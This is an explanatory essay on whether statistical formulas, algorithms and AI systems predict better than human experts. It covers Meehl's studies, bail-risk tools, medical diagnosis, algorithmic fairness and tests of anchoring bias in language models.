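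Many of the studies Meehl reviewed fell short of this standard, sometimes in ways that favoured the experts. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his accounts of several. In one, by Sarbin, a clerk predicted the grades of 162 new university students by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into a formula fitted to earlier students. Counsellors had both numbers, plus other test results, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The counsellors' predictions correlated with the grades at 0.35 for men and 0.69 for women, and the clerk's at 0.45 and 0.70. The differences could easily be due to chance, but the extra information gave the counsellors no visible advantage.

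An older study shows that it can be hard to say whether an expert or a formula does better. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 1,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons and gave each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors that applied to him, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, as did 19 of the 25 with fewer than five. By Meehl's figures, the formula was right for 76% of the men it classed as likely to succeed, while two prison psychiatrists were right for 85% and 80%. Among the men classed as likely to fail, the formula was right for 69% and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%.

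Meehl favoured the formula, because the psychiatrists could set doubtful men aside, whereas the formula had to classify everyone. But Burgess already knew how these men had turned out. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the formula's two figures as 86% and 51%, probably because he used a different cut-off between good and bad risks. Moving the cut-off makes one kind of prediction more reliable and the other less so.

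Meehl counted 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula was about as accurate as the experts or more accurate. He thought it was too early for a sweeping conclusion, because nearly all the studies dealt with predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from severe mental illness, and little was known about how skilled the experts were. He also didn't think it would help much to compare the formula with only the best expert, who might just have been the luckiest.

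Later reviews supported him. Grove and colleagues' *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) compared experts with mechanical rules in 136 studies. The rules were clearly better in 46% of them, the two were about equal in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in about 6%. Recht adds that when the rules did better, the margin was often wide. He also cites a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52% of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods, 38% were about even and 10% favoured the experts. Because ties are common in both reviews, there is much stronger evidence that a rule seldom does worse than an expert than that it usually does better.

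### Replacing judges with a model of themselves

Fitting a formula to outcomes requires a record of outcomes, which many organisations don't have. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested fitting the formula to the expert's own past judgements instead. This formula, called a model of the judge, predicts what the expert would say. It can predict outcomes more accurately than the expert because it always treats the same information the same way.

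Goldberg used ratings from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Hospitals had already diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic (an older term for less severe disorders such as anxiety). For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. These weights are the judge's policy, and Goldberg did not use the diagnoses to choose them.

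Accuracy here means the correlation with the diagnosis, and consistency means the correlation between judges' ratings and those of their own model. Goldberg's equation, slightly rearranged, is:

judge's accuracy = consistency × policy's accuracy + √(1 − consistency²) × departures' accuracy

The last term covers the judge's departures from the policy. Suppose a policy correlates with the outcome at 0.6, and a judge follows it with a consistency of 0.8. If the departures carry no information, the judge's accuracy is:

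0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.48

The model applies the same policy every time and scores 0.6. The judge loses 0.12 to inconsistency, and would beat the model only if the judge's departures from this policy correlated with the outcome at more than 0.2, which would make the second term larger than 0.12.

In Goldberg's data, the typical psychologist's policy had an accuracy of 0.31 and a consistency of 0.77. Departures from the policy carried some information, with a correlation of about 0.07, but they would have needed about 0.11 to make up for the inconsistency. The typical psychologist therefore had an accuracy of 0.28, slightly below the typical model. The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 86% of cases, and in 72% when Goldberg built it from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest.

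The gain was small, and averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did even better, at 0.35. Like the model, averaging removes much of the noise, but it requires every psychologist to rate every patient, whereas a model needs an expert only once.

A formula fitted to a judge's ratings copies some of the judge's errors. If all the psychologists gave too much weight to one of the 11 scores, so would their models. Correlation also can't reveal an error that is the same in every case. An examiner's marks can correlate perfectly with the true scores even if every mark is ten points too high, and a formula fitted to those marks will also be ten points too high. Fitting a formula would mostly remove the effect of an anchor that varied at random from case to case, but not the effect of one that was always high.

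### Dawes's equal weights

Goldberg attributed the models' success to judges having sound policies that they follow unreliably. Dawes and a colleague tested this by giving the inputs random weights. They made sure only that each input counted in the right direction, so that better test scores, for example, could never lower a prediction of someone's grades. They also tried giving every input the same weight. The table shows the correlation with the outcome in four studies:

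| What people predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
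| Academic staff's later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Formulas with random weights predicted about as well as the models of the judges, or better. The judges' particular weights therefore added little, and accuracy depended on choosing relevant inputs, knowing whether each one raised or lowered the prediction, and combining them consistently. Dawes concluded that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded from the biopsies did.

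Weighting inputs equally requires putting them on the same scale, by subtracting each input's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Dawes describes one applicant with an entrance exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. Suppose exam scores average 650 with a standard deviation of 100, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the second 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so the second ranks higher. If the raw numbers were added instead, grades would have almost no effect on the total.

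Exact weights often matter little because different weightings produce similar rankings. If two inputs are unrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second correlates at 0.8 with one that does the reverse. Weights fitted to a small set of cases can be worse than equal weights because they also fit chance patterns in those cases. Dawes advises having at least 15 or 20 cases per input before fitting weights.

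The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges' figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students and nobody could rate the applicants the university had turned down. Dawes also reports one published exception to the success of models of judges, in which bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers correctly predicted the outcome for 74% of the firms, and the models of them for 72%. When Goldberg rescaled the financial figures, most of the models were more accurate than the officers they were based on. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave correct predictions for 80% of the firms.

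Results like that one fit Gigerenzer's view that simple rules can work very well. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook on this research, finds it hard to reconcile experts' poor record against formulas with the evidence that people's shortcuts succeed in everyday conditions. It raises the possibility that experts do about as well as a human brain can with limited time and information. Dawes's results suggest another possibility, that experts have good enough rules but apply them inconsistently.

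### Medicine, where experts often hold their own

Recent medical evidence is less favourable to formulas. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. Most of the studies measured discrimination, the ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who goes on to have the outcome received a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the clinicians.

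Of 124 direct comparisons, 58 showed no significant difference, 31 favoured the models and 35 favoured the clinicians. Ties were about as common as in Grove and colleagues' review, but here the clinicians won slightly more of the remaining comparisons than the models did. The evidence is poor because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias. The two reviews are also hard to compare directly, since Grove and colleagues defined a win by the size of the gap rather than by statistical significance.

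The models were better calibrated than the clinicians, though only four studies compared calibration. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A doctor who estimates every patient's risk at twice its true value still ranks patients perfectly, so discrimination, which measures only ranking, doesn't reveal the bias. But if the hospital treats everyone whose estimated risk is above 30%, a patient whose true risk is 16% will be given an estimate of 32% and treated. Clinicians could therefore match a model on discrimination and still make worse decisions.

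*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found 46 comparisons covering 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar share of cases, and in nine of those 36 the rule also raised fewer false alarms. The rule missed fewer cases in two comparisons, but with more false alarms, and missed more cases in eight. Sanders and colleagues conclude that rules are rarely superior and that most differences reflect how cautiously each side set its threshold for a positive diagnosis. However, the nine comparisons with similar misses and fewer false alarms do look like wins for the rules.

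Clinicians may also do well because they usually have more information than the model uses. A doctor at the bedside can notice that a patient is grey and sweating, which a model built on age and blood tests leaves out. This makes the comparison an unfair test of whether doctors or models combine information better, but it is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to let a model replace the doctor's opinion.

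### The broken leg

Meehl recognised that experts can notice things a formula leaves out. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, because he goes on 90% of Fridays. But this week he has a broken leg, which a table of past Fridays is unlikely to include. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should ignore the formula.

An expert has good reason to override the formula when a fact is rare, clearly established and almost decisive. A feeling that this case is different is not enough, because experts can have that feeling about any case. Meehl proposed recording how often experts are right when they say a case is an exception. If they are right less often than the formula on those cases, they should follow the formula. The same check applies to a bail judge who overrides a risk score.

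The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because that depends on the person's own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill pointed out that if every patient were unique in this sense, doctors could not learn from earlier patients either. Meehl agreed with Allport that every case is unique, but replied that an expert who relies on experience is still generalising from other cases, so we can count how often the expert is right.

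### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht accepts this evidence but argues that the terms of the comparison nearly guarantee that the formula wins. Meehl's question covers only problems with a few possible outcomes and machine-readable information, and it compares the expert and the formula by their average success. Recht shows that under these conditions the best possible prediction is always a statistical one.

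Suppose 100 parolees have identical records and 30 of them reoffend. A common way to score a prediction is to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened, counting 1 for reoffending and 0 for not. A formula that gives all 100 people a 30% chance has an average error of:

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21

No other single number does better than 0.3, which scores 0.21. A judge who says 10% for half of the people and 50% for the other half, without being able to tell who will reoffend, scores 0.25. Each answer is 0.2 away from the average of 0.3, and the square of that noise is the extra 0.04. To beat 0.21, the judge would have to tell apart people with identical records, which takes information the formula does not have. Meehl's test rules that out by giving both sides the same information. Recht calls this "metrical determinism": the choice of measure determines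 which method is best.

The argument explains why a good formula is so hard to beat, but the evidence still matters. The formula's 30% has to come from data on earlier parolees, and it will be wrong if people or conditions have changed. How much accuracy experts lose through noise also has to be measured, because arithmetic alone can't determine it.

Whether an average is the right measure depends on the decision. A company that hires 100 people a year presumably wants as many of them as possible to do well, so it should care about the average. Recht is concerned with decisions such as a doctor's or a judge's, where the person deciding may consider benefits that nobody scored. Some of these decisions, such as how long a burglar's sentence should be, have no true value to score against.

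Recht also lists practical drawbacks. Statistical rules become less accurate as the population changes. Technology companies retrain theirs constantly, but medical risk scores may go unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. People who mostly follow a rule may lose their own expertise or stop paying attention. A comparison made when a formula is introduced would miss these problems, so an organisation that adopts one should repeat the comparison regularly.

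### Diagnosis by AI in 2026

Meehl thought open-ended questions would still need an expert. Diagnosis is open-ended because the doctor has to decide what to ask, which tests to order and which of thousands of diseases to consider. AI systems now do this too. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of one such system, MAI-DxO, described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system coordinates several AI models that work like a panel of doctors, asking for information, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis.

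The main test used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 22% without reference materials, 36% with them |
| Emergency admissions | 80% | 47% |

These gaps are far larger than those in the older studies of formulas, but part of the difference reflects knowledge of rare diseases rather than how people combine what they know, since reference materials alone raised the doctors' score by 14 points. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the system's advantage comes from avoiding anchoring or noise. MAI-DxO also isn't a fixed formula like Burgess's. It uses language models, which can give different answers to the same case and may have their own biases.

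The simulation also differed from practice in ways that probably widened the gap. The doctors were generalists, while in a hospital specialists or teams would handle cases this hard. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward 'Medical Superintelligence' in Healthcare* notes that an earlier version of the test used curated case records instead of live patients. A record contains clear answers, whereas a real patient may be confused, forget a symptom or get worse before the results arrive. The emergency cases were closer to ordinary work but also simulated. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better.

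Another *Science* study, from April 2026, had similar results with real hospital cases. Researchers in Boston tested an OpenAI model in a series of experiments, one of which used the records of emergency patients. The model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). But doctors had already treated these patients, so the model's answers could not affect their care. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) advises clinicians to use such models only for second opinions until prospective trials have been done. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston are starting a study of MAI-DxO with real patients in the emergency department and on the wards.

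## Testing judges and algorithms when only some outcomes are seen

A court deciding on bail wants to know whether the defendant will come back for trial, but it finds out only if it releases them. Someone who waits in jail can't fail to appear, so the records never show whether jailing that person was necessary. Earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, which researchers call the selective labels problem. Banks face it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid a loan.

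Missing outcomes affect the formula itself as well as its comparison with judges. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model fitted to the observed outcomes estimates how often defendants fail to appear among those a judge chose to release, not among all defendants. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the records don't mention tattoos. The only young defendants with observed outcomes are then those without tattoos, so the model underestimates the risk of releasing those who have them.

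### Comparing strict and lenient judges

In many courts, the judge who hears a case is simply whoever is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose two judges each hear 100 cases. The strict judge releases 60 people, of whom 6 fail to appear, and the lenient judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. The failure rate among the extra 20 people is:

(12 − 6) ÷ (80 − 60) = 30%

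This is an estimate for people the strict judge would have jailed, and it rests on three assumptions. The two sets of cases must be alike on average, which researchers can partly check from the records. The judges must affect whether people return only by releasing or jailing them, not, for example, by giving sterner warnings. And the lenient judge must release everyone the strict judge would release.

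The last assumption is the hardest to defend. If the strict judge is better at spotting risk, some of the 60 may be safe people whom the lenient judge would have jailed, and the 30% then reflects differences in both skill and leniency. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) note in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that the assumption in effect requires all judges to be equally good at predicting, which rules out the differences in skill that their study set out to measure.

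The calculation also doesn't cover the 20 people both judges would jail. Releasing everyone would lead to 12 failures if none of those 20 failed to appear, and 32 if all of them did. One way to narrow this range is to extend the trend in the failure rate among released defendants, which rose from 10% to 15% as the release rate rose from 60% to 80%. A straight line gives 20% if the court releases everyone, which implies 8 failures among the last 20 people. Nobody can check that the line stays straight, and according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method of filling in such outcomes depends on unverifiable assumptions.

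### A simulated release rule for New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, final version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a machine-learning model to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk that state law directed judges to consider.

Their most reliable comparison starts with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and simulates jailing more of them, in order of predicted risk. These defendants' outcomes are known, so there is no need to guess how people in jail would have behaved if released. Stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the lenient ones did, which reduced failures to appear by 18.7%. Jailing by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. The stricter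 judges did not consistently choose the defendants with the highest predicted risk. The second most lenient fifth could have jailed all their additional defendants from the riskiest 12%, but only a third came from that group.

The better-known result comes from using the model to decide every case. At the judges' release rate, it would have reduced failures by about 25%, or it could have kept failures the same while jailing about 42% fewer people. But the model would release some people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume that these people would behave like similar defendants whom judges had released.

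They also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear. The model's advantage shrank to roughly a 14% reduction in failures or a 19% reduction in jailing. Some advantage remained because most of the gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and whose outcomes were therefore recorded. The data are good evidence that the model ranked defendants better than the judges did, but the 25% estimate is less certain, and it also assumes that judges would always follow the model.

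Noise explains part of why the judges did poorly. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model of the judges' own decisions, as Goldberg had done with psychologists, and it did better than the judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 percentage points more people than the most lenient fifth, and failures fell by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of additional people, starting with those the model predicted judges were most likely to jail, would have cut failures by 13.4%. On average, what judges noticed beyond the records seems to have made their decisions worse.

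### Separating a mistake from private information or a different aim

A judge who releases a risky defendant may know something reassuring that isn't in the file, or may think that jailing an innocent person is worse than a missed hearing. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for both possibilities.

Suppose a judge releases every defendant whose chance of failing to appear in court seems to be below some cut-off. The judge may choose any cut-off and use any private information. If the judge's predictions are accurate, then in every group of defendants, those released must miss court at a rate below the cut-off, and those jailed would have missed it at a rate above the cut-off.

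Suppose that among defendants who look high-risk on paper, 50% of those the judge released failed to appear. Among defendants who look low-risk, outcomes from more lenient judges show that at most 30% of those this judge jailed would have failed to appear. A single risk cut-off would have to be at least 50% to explain the releases and at most 30% to explain the jailings, so the judge has made a prediction mistake. Private information can't explain the result, because the judge had already used it when deciding whom to release.

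A judge could still appear to make mistakes by deliberately using different cut-offs for different people, such as a more forgiving one for the young. The test can allow for this by comparing young defendants only with one another. But if the test allowed a separate cut-off for every kind of defendant, any set of decisions would pass. Researchers therefore have to decide which characteristics might matter to the judge for their own sake, and a wrong choice could make an unusual aim look like a mistake.

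Rambachan tried several such lists. Between 20% and 32% of judges failed the test, depending on the list, which is why the headline finding is that at least 20% make systematic mistakes. The data came from the same 758,027 cases, but the percentage refers to the 25 busiest judges, who heard 243,118 of them (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*), so 20% is five judges. Courthouse News took the figure to mean that algorithms would be 20% more accurate than judges, a different claim that the test can't support.

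The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. They erred most clearly on the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and the fifth with the highest, and all the judges passed when Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the cases in between. Decisions improved when an algorithm replaced judges in the cases where they made systematic mistakes. Whether replacing them everywhere would help depends on how bad a policymaker thinks it is to jail someone who would have returned to court.

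### When judges override an algorithm

Judges in these simulations could not overrule the model, whereas courts normally give them a risk score and let them decide. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large city on the US East Coast, where an algorithm recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

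To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the 85% it rated safest. A judge who agreed with the algorithm's ranking but was more lenient than its designers would score the same as the algorithm. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by extending the trend across judges, as in the example above. Without random assignment, the data would have been consistent with any share of judges from 0% to 98% doing worse than the algorithm.

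With it, the estimate was 90%. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher on average than under the algorithm, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, which is evidence that Meehl's broken-leg exceptions exist and that some people can recognise them. Most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify these people. The judges who beat the algorithm resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, though fewer had worked in law enforcement.

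Both groups used the information in the score similarly but differed in how they used everything else. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release. This looks like a recency or availability effect outside the laboratory, since one defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant.

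Different aims are less likely to explain the results here than in most settings, because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or only missed hearings. Judges might still have pursued aims the law forbids, which would mean they did their legal job badly even if they predicted misconduct well.

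### Giving the advice at random

None of these studies shows whether judges decide better with an algorithm's advice than without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial of such advice in Dane County, Wisconsin. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, with a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the person without it.

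Randomly assigning advice to cases makes it possible to compare errors despite selective labels. Suppose that in 100 cases without advice, the judge requires bail from 30 people, and 10 of the others commit a crime. In 100 cases with advice, the judge requires bail from 34, and 7 of the others commit a crime. The two groups should contain the same number of people who would offend if released without bail, so with advice the judge must have required bail from three more of them. The judge required bail from four more people in total, so one more bail decision was needless. Errors therefore fell by two overall, and we can calculate this without knowing how many of the original 30 bail decisions were right.

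In the real trial, the algorithm's advice made no significant difference to the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing them, but still went against them in about 30% of cases. Following the algorithm every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly by requiring bail from people who would not have offended.

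This is consistent with the New York simulation. The Wisconsin tool was a simple points score, and when it disagreed with the judge it was usually harsher. A harsher cut-off produces more needless bail even if the tool ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues removed the difference in harshness by matching release rates, whereas the trial tested the recommendations as the court would receive them.

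### A recommendation can work like a default

An algorithm usually supplies both a prediction and a recommendation, and judges may respond to either. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the two effects using a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there already had access to risk levels, but in June 2011 the state began recommending that they not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The method of calculating risk stayed the same.

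After the policy added a recommendation to the risk prediction, decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk ones. Some of the increase occurred because the policy also required judges to look at the risk level, which Albright estimates they had previously used in about 80% of cases. After allowing for that, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the high-risk line, though it should have had no effect if judges cared only about the prediction.

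Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges can easily see that such defendants are low-risk without a score, so new information is unlikely to explain the rise. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because if someone they release then commits a crime, they can say they followed the state's advice.

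Like a default, a recommendation marks one option as the normal one, though it is not strictly a default because the judge still has to choose. Whoever sets the cut-off for "moderate" risk can change how many people have to pay to be released. Albright's result also weakens an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues. In a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia, judges changed their decisions after receiving bail guidelines, and Kleinberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the judges had not already been achieving their own aims. But the judges may have changed their decisions simply because the guidelines protected them from blame.

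### Ignoring advice and trusting it too much

Algorithms have had large effects on some decisions, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude in their review, *Man and Machine*, that the overall effects on bail and sentencing have been modest at most. They cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 studies in which risk tools were associated with less imprisonment (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). An odds ratio of 0.63 would lower a jailing rate of 30% to about 21%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, and the Wisconsin trial, with 1,891 cases, found no improvement in accuracy.

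One reason is that people often disregard an algorithm's advice. In an experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's prediction. New York's current pretrial release tool recommended unconditional release for nearly 80% of people charged with felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges followed that advice about half the time for nonviolent felonies and less than a third of the time for violent ones, according to Davis Vanguard's *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds* (2025). The judges weren't necessarily wrong, since they may have had information the tool didn't use or wanted a different cut-off.

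Lawyers have worried more about the opposite problem, automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice without checking it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found little sign of this among judges. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time. Still, Albright's results suggest that judges may follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Measuring how often they agree with the advice would not reveal this.

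*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from other fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. People who know a task well may be better at telling when to ignore the AI's advice. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* similarly found that people who could tell when a model would be useful also made more accurate forecasts.

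### Are the algorithms fair?

The best-known objection to risk scores came from the news organisation ProPublica, which examined the commercial tool COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. According to Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), COMPAS made errors about equally often for Black and white defendants. But among people who were not later rearrested, it had wrongly classed a larger share of Black defendants than white defendants as high-risk.

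Defenders of such tools reply that a score can mean the same thing for everyone and still produce this pattern. Suppose that 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend and 10% of those labelled low-risk do, whichever group they belong to. In one group 40 in every 100 people reoffend, and in the other 20 do:

| | Group with 40 reoffenders | Group with 20 reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 60 (36 reoffend) | 20 (12 reoffend) |
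| Labelled low-risk | 40 (4 reoffend) | 80 (8 reoffend) |
| Share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 24 ÷ 60 = 40% | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |

When the groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can give a label the same meaning in each group and also mislabel each group at the same rates, so somebody has to choose which matters more. The reply also relies on rearrests to measure reoffending, although rearrests depend partly on where the police look. The New York studies have an advantage here because they use missed court dates, which are less affected by policing patterns.

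A fair assessment must also compare the algorithm with the judges it would advise. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, used the random assignment of judges in New York to estimate how risky Black and white defendants really were. About two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups came from judges treating defendants of equal risk differently. Most of the judges who failed Rambachan's test also made their clearest mistakes in cases with Black defendants.

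In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, Black and Hispanic people made up about 90% of those jailed under the model, compared with 89% under the judges. When the researchers required the model to jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, nearly all of the reduction in missed hearings remained. A stricter limit lowered the minority share of the jail population and still led to fewer missed hearings than the judges' decisions did.

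Those results depend on courts following the model. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports that New York judges are more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant is Black, so even a tool that treats Black and other defendants alike can leave a racial gap in who goes to jail. The data scientist Cathy O'Neil, quoted by Courthouse News, makes the more basic objection that people don't agree on when a court should jail someone before trial. A simulation can show how many missed hearings a given jailing rate would prevent, but it can't settle how many would have to be prevented to justify jailing a person.

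## Checking whether language models make the same errors

Organisations use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to grade written work, check messages against rules and recommend decisions. Unlike a fixed formula, which gives the same defendant the same risk score every time, a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions. Its answer can also change with the wording of the question, the order of the options or an irrelevant number in the text. A language model can therefore be both noisy and biased, and researchers can test it in much the same way as a person.

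In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (October 2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues took the dice experiment previously run on lawyers and repeated it with Jev 1.13.0, a model that gives probabilities for preset answers instead of writing text. They mentioned the sum of two dice, then described a shoplifting case. The model's average sentence was 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 months after a 9, while the lawyers' averages had been 5.28 and 7.81 months. Dividing each gap by the six points between the anchors gives an increase of 0.05 months per point for Jev and 0.42 for the lawyers.

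### What has to change in the test

Researchers replace participants with repeated calls to the same model. Unlike a person, the model can answer both versions of a question without comparing them, provided each call starts with no record of the earlier ones.

Repeated calls about one text show how a model grades that text but not how it grades others, so a test also needs a varied set of questions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (August 2026) collected 185,271 usable grades from eight models, but for only 20 texts, so they calculated their margins of error from differences between texts.

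The questions should also be new, because a model may have learned the answers to famous ones from its training data. Jev got a well-known version of the Linda problem right in all 500 attempts and an edited version wrong in all 500. Across 30 further scenarios, it broke the conjunction rule 54% of the time. Testing only the well-known version would have suggested that Jev never makes this error, although the results don't prove that it had memorised that version.

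Naming the experiment can change the result too. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (September 2026), Bose showed models several scripted wrong answers to an easy question about line lengths. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the wrong answers when the prompt presented the task as routine, but it went along 83% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. Two Llama models hardly ever did so with either prompt.

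A good control prompt differs from the test prompt only in the feature under study. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (June 2026), Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman told models about a random number from a slot machine, and in the control they replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. They averaged the results over 20 orders of the answer options, so that a preference for the first option could not be mistaken for anchoring. Low anchors lowered the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 14% of the range of options, and high anchors raised it by 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the shifts were 6% and 2%.

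### Anchoring is common but depends on what the model knows

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (October 2026), Kraishan tested Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3. "Reasoning" here means text that a model generates to work through a problem before answering. The study used five short management scenarios for each of six biases, and each model answered every version of each scenario ten times per setting.

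The score was the change in the average answer as a share of the scale, and it was positive when the answer moved in the usual human direction. If an anchor moves the average from option 5 to option 6.6 on an 11-option scale, the score is 1.6 ÷ 10 = 0.16. The anchoring score averaged 0.163 and was positive in all seven models. Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that went in the human direction.

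More reasoning did not clearly reduce bias. Across all six biases, the average size of the shift was 0.031 larger in reasoning models than in their counterparts (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so any average reduction in these scenarios is likely to be tiny. Bias also did not reliably fall as a model reasoned for longer, but this test was weaker because the limits Kraishan requested did not reliably control the length of reasoning. The limits went up to 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text), but GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged no more than 620. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Asking models to restate every number before answering lowered anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average, which could be due to chance.

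Anchoring can disappear when a model can answer correctly without the anchor. In Bose's tests of gpt-oss-120B, the median anchoring index was 0 for real facts and close to 1 for invented quantities. The value near 1 isn't clear evidence of bias, because the anchor was the only information the model had about those quantities. A model's confidence may matter more than whether its answer is correct, since Owusu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong, but not when they were right with low confidence.

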